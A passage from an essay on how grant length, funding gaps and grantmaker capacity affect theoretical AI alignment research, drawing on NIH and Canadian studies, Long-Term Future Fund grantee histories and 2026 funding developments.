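The institute's selectors may still have known things that the statistics did not capture, such as the contents of recommendation letters or unpublished results. If they were good at choosing scientists who would have made a breakthrough anyway, the comparison would wrongly credit the funding. Azoulay and colleagues regard the extra failures as evidence against this, since scientists who were simply on the rise should have failed less often.

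That argument is weaker than it looks, because failures rose by about as much as the total number of papers, so the share of papers that failed barely changed. The share that became major successes rose by about 40%. These shares are crude, since they come from dividing one estimate by another, but the pattern doesn't look like people simply taking bigger gambles, which should have raised the share of failures too. Better resources or better people could also produce this pattern.

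The study also cannot isolate the effect of grant length. As Myers and Tham point out, Hughes funding lasts longer, is larger and has fewer conditions, and its recipients were elite scientists who already had tenure or could expect it. The study is good evidence that a generous package suits exceptional biologists with secure jobs, but much weaker evidence that longer grants alone would achieve the same.

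Grant length and size are hard to separate in real data. Among 222,041 grants to large US universities between 2000 and 2012, each additional year was associated with about $500,000 more in total funding. Fewer than 1.5% of the grants lasted more than six years and paid less than $1 million. American funders have therefore hardly tried the small, long grants that would be most useful to a theorist.

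### When the money arrives late

Alignment researchers on successive grants worry about the months without funding between them. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of such gaps using the R01, the standard NIH project grant. An R01 lasts four or five years, after which the head of the laboratory can apply to renew it. Only about 20% of renewal applications succeed in a given year, and the study covers only projects that were renewed. In more than a fifth of these, the new money arrived over 30 days after the old money ran out.

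This restriction makes the comparison fairer, because every laboratory included eventually satisfied the reviewers. Tham and colleagues linked the grants to university payrolls, tax records, the census and publications. They then compared people in laboratories with a funding gap to people in laboratories without one, before and after the old grant expired.

Among staff of laboratories with a single R01, a funding gap raised the probability of having no job in the United States by three percentage points, or about 40%, and the effect lasted at least five years. About half of those who dropped out of US employment had left the country, and most published less than before. Those who stayed in US employment after a gap earned about 20% less than colleagues whose funding was continuous.

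Graduate students and postdocs bore most of the harm. Their probability of dropping out of US employment rose by 6.1 percentage points, while faculty showed no effect. Tham and colleagues attribute the difference to job contracts, since universities often keep paying faculty during a funding gap, while a postdoc's salary depends on the grant. One laboratory head told them of a technician who had already started another job when the renewal money arrived.

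In laboratories with several R01s, a gap in one had no measurable effect on anyone's employment or earnings. Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, found that laboratories affected by a funding delay spent about half as much as usual from three months before the delay until a year after it, and more than 90% less in the worst month. Most of the reduction was in payments to employees. Here too, the effect was smaller when the scientist had other grants.

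Tham and colleagues found that funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than gaps of one to three months. If the damage came from lost salary, longer gaps would be expected to do more harm, because the loss grows every month. The result makes more sense if people leave because they don't know whether the money will come, and laboratories usually don't know this when a grant expires. A funder may therefore achieve little by cutting a gap from four months to two, and would do more by deciding on the renewal six months before the current grant ends.

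The NIH has this problem even with grants of four or five years, and short grants need renewing much more often. Suppose a fifth of all renewals arrive late, as at the NIH, and the funder never refuses one. A theorist with five renewals in six years would then have a 67% chance of at least one gap, compared with 20% for a theorist on three-year grants, who needs only one renewal. The earlier calculations of renewal risk counted only refusals, so they somewhat understated the disadvantage of short grants.

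Laboratories with a funding gap might have differed from the others in ways the records don't show, although the two groups looked alike beforehand and the results held when Tham and colleagues accounted for how many times a project had to reapply. The study also measured careers rather than discoveries, so it doesn't show whether the people who left would have done important work.

### Small five-year grants in Canada

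Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) has long given university researchers small grants that last several years, which American funders rarely do. These Discovery Grants normally run for five years, though applicants can ask for less time, according to guidance from the University of Guelph. An evaluation by NSERC (2022) found that the grants cost an average of 369 million Canadian dollars a year for roughly 10,000 holders at any one time, or about 37,000 dollars a year each. That is smaller than a small grant as defined earlier, because it doesn't pay the professor's salary. It helps to pay for students, supplies and travel.

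In the 2025 competition, 69% of researchers seeking their first renewal succeeded, as did 81% of those who had renewed before (NSERC, 2025). The rate was 38% for established researchers without a current grant. At those renewal rates, someone who wins a first grant and always reapplies has about a 56% chance of 15 years of continuous funding. With one-year grants and an 80% chance at each renewal, the chance would be about 4%. New researchers can also ask for a sixth year on their first grant, which would cover the six-year agenda in the earlier examples without a renewal.

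The low rate for people without a grant suggests that researchers who drop out of the programme probably find it hard to return. Some of these people have never held a grant, so the figures do not measure only what happens after a refusal. Still, a system that works well for current grant holders may disadvantage researchers who have had a bad period.

NSERC's *Report of the International Review of the Discovery Grants Program* (2008) considered the concern that a 70% success rate and an average grant of about $32,000 might spread money too thinly to support the best researchers at a world-class level. The later evaluation found the basic approach sound and recommended keeping it.

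*Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) tested whether larger grants were worth their cost. It compared the funding that researchers in three disciplines received from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council with four measures of their impact over four years: papers, citations, citations of their most-cited paper, and the number of highly cited papers. Researchers with more money had only slightly more impact, and each additional dollar tended to add less than the one before. Researchers who also had funding from Canada's health research agency were no more productive than those who didn't.

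Such a curve favours dividing the money. If impact rose with the square root of funding, for example, two researchers with $50,000 each would together have 41% more impact than one with $100,000. The actual relationship is uncertain. Reviewers tend to give larger grants to people with better records, which should make money look more effective than it is, so the weak link between grant size and impact is striking. But a Discovery Grant may be a small part of a laboratory's income, in which case its size is a poor guide to how much the laboratory had to spend.

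The case for concentrating funding also has some merit. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a 2025 review, sets out several arguments for it: a few scientists produce a large share of the important results, past performance predicts future performance fairly well, small groups often lack the critical mass for people to build on each other's ideas, and some instruments are too expensive to divide. Theoretical research doesn't need such instruments, but the point about critical mass applies to it.

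### What carries over to alignment theory

The findings about funding gaps transfer best, because they concern whether people stay rather than how many citations they collect. An independent theorist on one grant is in much the same position as a postdoc in a single-grant laboratory, and has no university to pay their salary when the money is late. Losing the theorist may harm the research more, because a laboratory head can continue the work after a postdoc leaves, but a lone theorist has no colleague to do so.

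A theorist can keep working while spending money only on rent, whereas a biologist without money for supplies may have to halt experiments. A theorist with savings might therefore get through a funding gap that would cause a laboratory to lose its staff. But a theorist may also have more reason to leave during a gap, because AI companies want people with mathematical and programming skills and often pay more than a charitable grant. The biomedical staff who had to move earned less afterwards, while a theorist might earn much more and have less reason to return.

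Citation evidence is a poorer guide for theoretical alignment research. Citation counts are useful only where a community recognises good results and writes papers that use them. Someone who improves a bound in learning theory has such a community, but someone who proposes a new definition of an agent may have a dozen competent readers, several of whom publish on forums that citation databases don't cover. By the measures of Azoulay and of Fortin and Currie, the learning theorist would look much more successful whether or not the work mattered more for alignment. The 96% increase in top papers among Hughes investigators therefore can't be used to forecast results in theory. Part of that increase may also have come from equipment and staff, which theorists need less.

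The Canadian results need a different adjustment, because we can expect diminishing returns only once a researcher has enough to live on. A professor with half the usual Discovery Grant still has a full salary and can work with fewer students. An independent theorist with half a salary has to find another job, and may do much less than half the research. Long grants of this size are cheap only because a university pays most of the cost. Five years of Discovery funding is about 185,000 Canadian dollars, while five years of a theorist's salary and expenses, at the earlier figure of $150,000 a year, would be 750,000 US dollars. Dividing that sum among five people would not give any of them enough time to develop a theory.

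Preferences for money over time probably differ too. Myers and Tham found that professors cared relatively more about time if they needed little capital, were averse to risk or had trouble raising money elsewhere. The fifth of the sample with the most of these traits would give up about $71,000 for an additional year, compared with $44,000 for the fifth with the fewest. Many alignment theorists resemble the first group, except that they depend on grants for their salary, and professors in the survey who did so tended to care more about money. Given a choice between a larger one-year grant and a smaller yearly sum for three years, the theorists would probably choose three years. Longer grants could therefore help theory by attracting different applicants, even if they changed nobody's behaviour.

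It is less clear whether a longer grant would make an independent theorist bolder. Untenured professors may have ignored the length of a grant because a tenure committee would judge them first. An independent theorist has no such committee and works to the grant's timetable, so extending the grant should help. But the professors may have ignored it because only a secure job makes risk tolerable. In that case, three years of funding would not be enough, and a theorist would go on choosing problems that look good to the next employer. The survey is consistent with both explanations. The lemonade experiment slightly favours the first, since modestly changing the consequences of early failure was enough to make people explore more.

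A fund could run an experiment to test whether longer grants keep more theorists working on an agenda. Myers and Tham considered a field experiment too expensive for their questions, because the median grant at the universities they studied is $300,000 over three years. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant was about a seventh of that. A fund could choose 40 theorists it wanted to support, give a random half of them one-year grants and the other half three-year grants at the same yearly rate, and check after six years who was still working on the agenda. Twenty people in each group would be enough to detect a gap as wide as the one in the earlier renewal example (33% against 80%), but probably not a difference of 15 points.

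## What happened to alignment theorists who lived on short grants

Until a fund runs an experiment of that kind, the closest substitute is the record of grants already made. The Long-Term Future Fund's record is unusually full because for several years its managers publicly explained most of their decisions, including their doubts. Little of that record concerns theory. In May 2021, EA Funds reported 27 grants worth about $1.65 million. By a generous count, four of them paid for theoretical alignment research, totaling about $128,000, or 8% of the money.

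### An outside count of results

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) checked how the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019 had turned out at least two years later. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. For the other 23, he searched Google and two forums where grantees often publish, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and compared each result with what one might have expected.

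| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%), which made up 41% of the money, met or beat expectations. Sempere put the success rate lower, at 30 to 40%. He found that disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund that bets on a few large successes.

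The six grants in the last row matter most for theory. If all six had met expectations, the success rate would be 74% instead of 48%. They were also larger, at about $48,000 each compared with $30,000 for the rest. Sempere first took silence as a sign of failure, but following up on some of the grants showed him that a few had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to judge, as a theorist's discarded definitions would be.

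The counts combine theory grants with everything else the fund supported. Sempere kept most of his individual assessments private because a wrong or harsh one could hurt the grantee, and neither of the two he published is about theory. One covers a grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average audience per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000 after the grant, but Sempere could not tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher. For a theory grant, he would have lacked even the audience figures.

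Sempere also noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. That fits Gross and Bergstrom's proposal to pay for completed work, although a theorist may need years to complete a piece of work.

Sempere's figures are useful as a rough success rate for small, speculative grants, but they can't show whether a line of research survived, because he followed grants rather than people. Someone whose grant met every expectation in 2019 could have left the field in 2020.

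### Three grantees from 2021

Adam Shimi's $60,000 grant was meant as temporary support. He had finished a doctorate in distributed computing in 2020 and wanted a job at a research organization, but the pandemic had made one hard to find. Gleave wrote that he sets a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because it is hard to be productive alone. Gleave made an exception partly because Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, was informally mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week, and partly because Shimi intended to find an employer.

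Shimi joined Conjecture, an AI company in London, and in 2022 ran a programme there for people with new conceptual approaches to alignment. The grant therefore supported him until he found a job. It did less for the research on goal-directedness, which still has no formal definition that most researchers accept. Shimi's move would count as a loss under a strict retention test, even though it was the purpose of the grant.

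Alexander Turner received $30,000 three times from the same fund, in April 2019, September 2020 and spring 2021. He worked on impact measures, which are formal ways to penalise an AI system for side effects on its surroundings, and on the conditions under which AI designs would seek power. Turner was doing a PhD throughout, so he would still have had an institution if a renewal had been late or refused.

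Oliver Habryka, who recommended all three grants, thought in 2019 that impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of alignment. He said he would probably not have made the grant without the endorsement of researchers he trusted. He was impressed that Turner had read and reviewed many mathematics textbooks in public, formed hypotheses early and asked for criticism of them. By September 2020 Habryka was still sceptical of the approach but "substantially more open" to the idea that it would yield something. He did little further investigation for the third grant.

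After 17 months, Habryka knew much more about Turner and somewhat more about impact measures. That is more than a funder learns in the worse scenarios in the earlier table on staged funding. But Turner wrote clearly and published often. A theorist who spent the first year working alone without sharing any writing would give a fund manager much less evidence, however good the ideas were.

Turner's work accumulated. He planned to use the third grant to continue, and perhaps finish, formalising what he had been developing for years. After his doctorate, however, he joined Google DeepMind, and most of his later research consists of experiments on trained models rather than theory. The fund had approved his applications three times, so a refusal is unlikely to explain the shift. A company salary or a change of mind about what was worth doing could explain it.

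Joe Collman's output was harder to see when he received his third grant. According to *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, the fund had supported him in November 2019 and September 2020, and now paid him another $35,000. He studied ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One of these is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a human judges. Collman had identified a new problem with debate and devised a variant that splits each debater into separate agents and keeps one of them ignorant of certain facts. He argued that this would lead to better behaviour. Gleave could not fully assess the variant because it had no detailed write-up.

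Gleave hesitated over Collman's "limited tangible research output" after several years of funding. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt, reasoning that risky problems may not produce early results, but said he would give concrete output more weight at any future renewal.

In Manso's terms, the fund tolerated early failure twice, then warned that it would not do so for much longer. This is defensible, since a detailed write-up would have let other people check the idea. But anyone in Collman's position who wanted a fourth grant would have had a reason to choose a problem he could finish and present within the year. Gleave seems to have understood this difficulty but still felt he needed some output to evaluate.

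### John Wentworth, 2021 to 2025

Hubinger, a guest manager at the fund in 2021, argued that researchers who have done good work deserve "a sort of tenure", so that they feel free to pursue ideas that others find unconvincing. He applied this argument to John Wentworth, whose $35,000 grant got the maximum score from four of the fund's six managers. Hubinger also relied on the favourable opinions of two agent foundations researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski.

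Unlike tenure, though, the grant came with no promise about future years. Wentworth later applied to the fund again. Habryka evaluated that application partly through a conversation with him, published as *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* so that other people could learn about the research too. This kept the funder close to the work, as Gross and Bergstrom's model favours, and readers benefited from some of the time spent on the application.

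Wentworth's agenda has stayed the same since then. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) he explains it with the example of gas molecules in a box. Every collision magnifies any uncertainty about how the molecules are moving, so an observer's knowledge of individual molecules soon becomes useless for prediction. Only a few quantities that the collisions leave unchanged remain useful, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. An alien or an AI system would have to use the same quantities, because the physics of the gas determines which ones remain useful. Wentworth wants a general theory of when this happens. If AI systems form the same concepts as people for this kind of reason, researchers might be able to find those concepts inside a system and direct it towards a chosen goal.

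According to the "telephone theorem", information that persists over a long time or distance must be approximately conserved, as energy is in the gas. Work on "natural latents", the main project of 2023 and 2024, builds on this by adding two conditions for a good summary of a system. The summary must be recoverable from many different parts of the system, and it must account for whatever the parts have in common. A summary that meets both conditions contains all the information that travels between the parts. Wentworth has since used natural latents to study how a mind might divide an electronic circuit into separate wires and transistors.

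By the end of 2025 Wentworth was looking for what he calls the next foothold, and described the search as "wide open, very exploratory". The open questions include how to represent the information in a summary and how to find the laws that connect one summary quantity with another, as the gas laws connect pressure and temperature. Annual renewal suits this kind of search less well than it suits work like his in 2023 and 2024, when he had theorems to show. A reviewer who looked only at the results from 2025 would have seen a few more papers on the old topic and a list of questions.

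Wentworth passes the retention test, and the accumulation test too if one accepts his account. One reader of the 2025 update did not accept it. He objected that natural latents lump together importantly different things and that progress looked slow compared with Wentworth's own expectations, though he admitted he had not followed the research in detail since the summer of 2024. Both could be right, since results can build on each other without getting much closer to the goal.

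There is less to report about whether Wentworth has trained successors. He now works with a colleague, David Lorell, which is more than a single-salary grant would normally support, but far from a group of researchers who could continue his work. The gaps in his income are also hard to reconstruct, because his annual plans cover research and not money.

### Abram Demski after MIRI

Abram Demski worked at MIRI for years before it closed its agent foundations programme in 2024, and has since continued the work on grants and donations. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026), he reports that this money covered 2025 and would cover 2026, and that he was raising funds for 2027. He also had savings or other resources that would last longer.

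Demski began looking for the next year's money almost a year before he needed it. The NIH studies suggest this is wise, since uncertainty about funding seems to drive people out. A reserve helps for the same reason. Someone earlier in their career, with no savings and no reputation among donors, could not easily copy him.

Reporting took him much less work than a full grant application would. The update he wrote was about a page long, and he wrote it mainly because Manifund, the website where he raises money, reminded him to.

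Demski's two recent papers are a clear example of accumulation. Both concern agents that can take actions affecting their own future reasoning. The first, *Understanding Trust*, treats self-modifying actions as a separate class with known, certain effects. The second, *Communication & Trust*, drops that assumption and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski fairly calls the second paper an incremental improvement, which is the kind of work the test is meant to detect. He also draws on other people's results, and bases most of his hope for the next steps on Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts.

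He has done more to train successors than one would expect of someone on a small grant. In spring 2025 he mentored four people through AI Safety Camp, a training programme. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, co-authored the first paper, and the group kept meeting weekly after the programme ended. He then signed up to mentor in summer 2026 at MATS, another programme for new researchers.

The camp itself had depended on the same kind of money. The Long-Term Future Fund gave it $85,000 in 2021, when Habryka's main worry was that participants had too little contact with experienced researchers. One grant pays an experienced theorist and another pays for a programme that brings in beginners. Together they do part of what a university department does, but neither provides a job afterwards. Vanessa Kosoy's group, CORAL, cannot guarantee jobs either. As a mentor in a 2026 summer fellowship,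 Kosoy told applicants that exceptional fellows might get a paid research position there, depending on available funding.

Paying for assistants one at a time is another way around the limit, but the work can be disrupted when an assistant leaves. In spring 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave David Reber $3,273 to work with Michael Cohen, a theorist at Oxford, on a demonstration of an agent that avoids unfamiliar risks. Bergal and colleagues report that Reber had stopped working with Cohen by the July round. In that round the fund paid James Bernardi $28,320 for eight months on the same project, which he had to learn from the beginning.

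Demski's case is good evidence that annual grants can keep an established theorist at work for at least two or three years after an employer withdraws. It doesn't show that such grants can produce a theorist like him, because MIRI paid him for many of the years in which he developed his ideas and became known for them, and donors are now willing to fund more of that work.

### The people who are hard to find

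Wentworth and Demski are easy to track because they write about their research every year. People who gave up in 2022 don't publish annual updates, so they are easy to overlook, and this can make short grants look much better than they are.

If 30 theorists start on one-year grants, with the same 80% chance at each renewal as before, about ten are still funded in the sixth year. With three-year grants, 24 would be. Someone who interviewed three theorists still active that year would hear three stories of persistence in either case, and could not tell from them whether the system had lost 20 people or six.

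A list of everyone who started would solve this problem. The fund's payout reports provided one for the early years, which let Sempere count the grants he knew almost nothing about. In 2021 the fund made public reports optional for grantees, so anyone who repeats his exercise for later years will start from an incomplete list.

Even a complete list would not show what the grantees would have done without the money. Turner would probably have finished his doctorate anyway. Shimi might have found a job a few months later, or gone back to distributed computing. Wentworth had published a great deal before the 2021 grant and might have continued more slowly in his spare time.

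The best available comparison is probably between grantees and applicants who narrowly missed. The managers scored applications, so the fund's files could show who fell just below the cutoff, and those people should resemble the grantees just above it. Counting how many in each group were still doing theory five years later would give a decent estimate of a grant's effect. But a round has perhaps four theory grants, so collecting enough cases would take many rounds. The comparison would also measure only the effect of getting a grant at all. Measuring the effect of a longer grant would require comparing grants of different lengths.

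### How a second round disappeared

All these people had a funder that kept making grants for years. Applicants cannot count on this, as the Alignment Project shows, even though it awarded an unusually large amount of money in one round.

On 20 February 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release from the science ministry, DSIT, promised a second round in the summer. In March, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still said applications were expected to reopen in summer 2026. By mid-August, UK AISI had withdrawn that promise, and there is no sign that a second round has opened since.

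The programme's page gives no reason for the missing round. Staff changes are one possibility. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, left to start the nonprofit Resolution with colleagues including Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project. More of the team's researchers joined them. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that he left for family reasons and praises the institute warmly. The timing fits, but neither he nor Resolution connects the departures with the missing round.

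A general shortage of money looks less likely. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement describes testing, research and technical standards, but does not mention grants for alignment. A funder can evidently grow while one of its grant programmes stops, so a theorist can learn little about the chance of renewal from the size of the funder's budget.

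The lapse probably hurt two groups. The first is the 41 shortlisted applicants whom UK AISI turned down. UK AISI had worked with them on their plans and budgets, so they had already done most of the work for a strong second application when they lost the chance to submit it. The second group is the winners. A one-year project that began in spring 2026 will need new money in spring 2027. The institute's other academic grants may suit a professor but will be less useful to a theorist without a university affiliation.

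Resolution, a new nonprofit, reports in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* a grant of $108 million from a large philanthropic funder, plus $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. That is several times what the Alignment Project awarded, but most of it will pay for Resolution's own research, with only a small budget for grants to others. Resolution has also said that it does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and that it may unintentionally make things harder for them. The year 2026 was probably a good one for an experienced theorist willing to join an organization, but it may well have been worse than the total suggests for a newcomer with an unusual idea.

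Lapses of this kind make the earlier estimates of renewal risk too optimistic. The Long-Term Future Fund made its first grants in 2017 and closed in 2026, so a 10% chance of closure each year is plausible. The Alignment Project has so far run only one round. If a six-year agenda depends on one programme with that risk, and each renewal still has an 80% chance while the programme is open, the chance of six funded years falls from 33% to 19% with one-year grants. With three-year grants it falls from 80% to 58%, because the theorist needs the programme to be open only once, at the end of the third year.

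## What researchers and grantmakers say about short grants

Some alignment researchers worry that theorists will keep winning grants but move to problems whose results are easier to show. They worry about this more than about refused renewals or closed programmes, which end a theorist's work more visibly.

### The complaint about legible output

The complaint runs roughly like this:

1. Before renewing a grant, a funder wants evidence that the work is going well.
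2. Hard theoretical work gives an outsider little such evidence in its first years.
3. Other alignment work gives plenty within months.
4. Frequent renewals therefore move people and money from hard theory to work that is easier to show, whether or not it matters more.

John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a first project, perhaps on a short grant. Alice tries "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when the sensors people rely on give false readings. Bob works on debate, the method of supervision that Joe Collman studied. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying. It is easier to see that Bob has results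 than to measure whether they make AI less dangerous. When this happens across a whole field, most people end up working on easy problems. Wentworth calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there.

Short grants are consistent with this story, but Wentworth doesn't mainly blame them. Alice is right that she has no traction, and he says funders who stopped paying someone like her would be right about her lack of results. A three-year grant might only have given her longer to fail. He also describes a third newcomer, Carol, who glimpses the hard part of the same problem, sees no way to approach it and turns back to something easier within seconds, which no grant length would change.

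He proposes recruiting different people. He thinks the field has relied too much on student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. He would rather recruit people with about the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who in his experience can see where to start, and give them a community largely separate from the existing field. If he is right, longer grants mainly help the few theorists who have already made some progress but are far from their next result.

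In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) applies the word "legible" to problems instead of results. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back an AI system until someone solves it. Dai argues that solving such problems may not help, and may even do harm, because it brings forward the release of advanced systems while more obscure problems remain unsolved. He adds that problems obscure to leaders are also likely to be obscure to researchers and funders, who therefore neglect them.

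Theoretical research can have a legible purpose without legible progress, or the reverse. A proof in learning theory may be easy to check even if few policymakers could say why it matters. Most people understand why an AI system should not deceive them, but a year spent trying to define deception may leave nothing to show. Much of agent foundations has neither kind of legibility, so theorists have to persuade a funder that the question matters before any sign of progress will count.

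Dai also considers making an obscure problem widely understood almost as good as solving it. A short grant could pay for a clear essay or a worked example, which might do that within a year and would leave the next applicant with less to explain.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a theorist who used to work at MIRI, argues for patience in an online discussion, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026). He would like people to take up difficult questions and develop them over time, keeping even their key ideas provisional for years. He estimates that three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would still not come close to solving the problem. He mentions the mathematicians Alexander Grothendieck and Peter Scholze as models. Grothendieck did much of his best-known work at a research institute near Paris, and Scholze became a full professor at 24, so neither had to reapply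 for his salary every year.

But Benson-Tilsen does not mention grants when he asks why so few people work this way. He suggests overconfidence, insufficient ability or some other cause, and says he may be deluded. All three writers believe that difficult and obscure questions get too little attention, but Manso's model and the lemonade experiment are still better evidence for the claim that short grants are to blame.

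### Replies to the complaint

One reply is that theorists need deadlines because theory can drift. In the same discussion, another participant says that many problems in agent foundations are ill-defined or too hard to be tractable. His example is "counterlogicals", statements about what would follow if some mathematical truth were false. No such objects exist, so a theorist must first decide, on philosophical grounds, which properties they ought to have, and could spend a decade revising the list. He compares agent foundations with computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot do, where most problems are intractable and people make progress in the parts that have enough structure.

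On this view, having to show results every year steers researchers toward questions they can answer, as a good supervisor would. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay likewise defends much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting as "correct prioritization by tractability". However, the critic of agent foundations wants problems that are both tractable and relevant to AI. Funders deciding whether to renew a grant can judge tractability much more easily than relevance, because they can see that a theorem exists but have to argue about whether it matters.

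Funders also struggle to distinguish slow progress from failure. Suppose that one in ten theorists on a hard problem is on a productive path and has a 30% chance each year of showing something persuasive, while the other nine never will. After one year without a persuasive result, the chance that a given theorist is on a productive path falls from 10% to 7%. After three such years it is still about 4%, and the funder has spent $450,000 at the earlier figure of $150,000 a year. A funder who stops after one year is acting on weak evidence, but waiting for strong evidence is expensive. The theorist may know no better than the funder whether the path is productive.

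A funder can learn more by asking what a researcher came to understand than by asking for results. By the end of her project, Alice understood why her problem was hard. If she had written that down clearly, the next person could have started from there, and a competent reader could have judged whether she had thought well. Funders could still misjudge the work, since people can also write good accounts of failures that taught them little. But a theorist could at least report honestly on a discarded definition.

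Some theorists do produce results that others can check within the term of a grant. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda for UK AISI's Alignment Project, aims to produce new algorithms, impossibility results and ways to predict when training will fail. An impossibility result proves that no method of a certain kind can work, and readers can check the proof even if they disagree with its author about everything else. Wentworth's theorems on natural latents are another example of checkable results. He says many of the people he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, were making progress, so the field was not selecting them out. The theorists most at risk of being selected out are those between results, which over a long agenda probably includes every good theorist at some point.

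Theorems may be losing some of their value as evidence, though. The discussion Benson-Tilsen took part in began because amateurs were getting AI systems to prove theorems that would once have made a mathematician's career. A grantmaker could once treat a new proof as a sign of months of skilled work. Now it matters more who chose the question and why, which is harder to assess.

Theory may also have lost people for reasons unrelated to grants. One commenter on Wentworth's essay says that when MIRI more or less declared defeat on agent foundations, many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed. One of the essay's reviewers disputes that there has been a decline, saying that the field grows every year and that many agent foundations approaches are part of that growth.

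### Too few people to read proposals

Grantmakers tend to talk instead about their own shortage of time. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He has low confidence in this estimate, which took him 20 minutes. These people directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and he expected the total for 2026 to exceed a billion.

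Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), by far the largest funder of AI safety. He regularly saw proposals there that might have deserved a grant but were rejected or long delayed because nobody had time to evaluate them. Small funds have had the same problem. In a comment on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, an applicant said they had applied in late April, emailed twice over four months and still had no reply. The fund apologised.

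Luke Muehlhauser writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. He is a managing director there and was advertising jobs, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. Several readers were unconvinced. The writer Scott Alexander said he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which he has sometimes evaluated grants, hires temporary evaluators who distribute millions after a month or two of investigation. Another reader, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that only about 28 people work in AI safety for every grantmaker, which did not look like an impossible load.

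Muehlhauser gave Alexander several reasons why good grantees might still need money. Two are that Coefficient can't reassess each grantee every few months and that some grantees are waiting for a renewal or expansion that no one has time to investigate soon. A renewal can therefore arrive late even when the work is going well, and the NIH studies suggest that such a delay is enough to make people leave.

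Part of the shortage comes from how Coefficient chooses to use its staff. One of Muehlhauser's colleagues replied to Abramovitch that, besides judging applications, they spend much of their time creating new projects and helping existing grantees with their plans. Coefficient could read more theory proposals if it did less of this or investigated each proposal less thoroughly. Hazell's impression is that AI safety funders already require less thorough investigations than they used to.

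Hiring more grantmakers would not help if there were few good proposals to fund. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical grants at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged before its 2025 call for proposals that a lack of grantmakers had held back its technical funding. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few that were excellent and "shovel-ready", or ready to start at once. He was talking about technical safety in general. In the case of theory, there may be few good theorists to fund, or the search may have overlooked some, because a plan to spend three years looking for the right definition is unlikely to seem shovel-ready, even if it is good.

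### Large grants or quick rules

A funder with few staff can either make grants large enough to justify a long investigation of each, or find a way to approve small ones quickly. The 2025 figures below come from *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's funders. The averages are calculated from its totals, many of which are best guesses.

| Funder | Given | Grants | Average grant | Staff | Given per staff member | Grants per staff member |
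|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million | 70 | $5.7 million | 3 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 | 8 | $4.4 million | 11 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 | 1 | $6 million | 234 |

The bulletin's figure of 70 is higher than Hazell's estimate for the whole world, so it must include many people who don't investigate grants. Even so, Manifund makes over 70 times as many grants per staff member as Coefficient, while distributing a similar sum per staff member. It can do so because people outside its staff make many of the decisions. A theorist who needs $150,000 a year fits awkwardly between the two, since that is less than a tenth of Coefficient's average grant and almost six times Manifund's.

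Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to distribute at least $30 million in the first year. That would take 200 one-year grants of $150,000, or ten grants of $3 million to organisations. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post says that legal and operating costs grow with the number of grants and hardly at all with their size, and that grants to individuals or recipients abroad can add hidden costs. An overworked grantmaker therefore has good reason to prefer organisations, even with no prejudice against theorists who work alone.

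By the same arithmetic, longer grants would require fewer decisions. Distributing $30 million to individual theorists at $150,000 a year each would take 67 decisions with three-year grants, instead of 200 with one-year grants. A longer grant should be reviewed more carefully, but that probably wouldn't take three times as much work. A funder who is short of staff therefore has a practical reason to lengthen small grants, even if theoretical research has no special need for longer funding.

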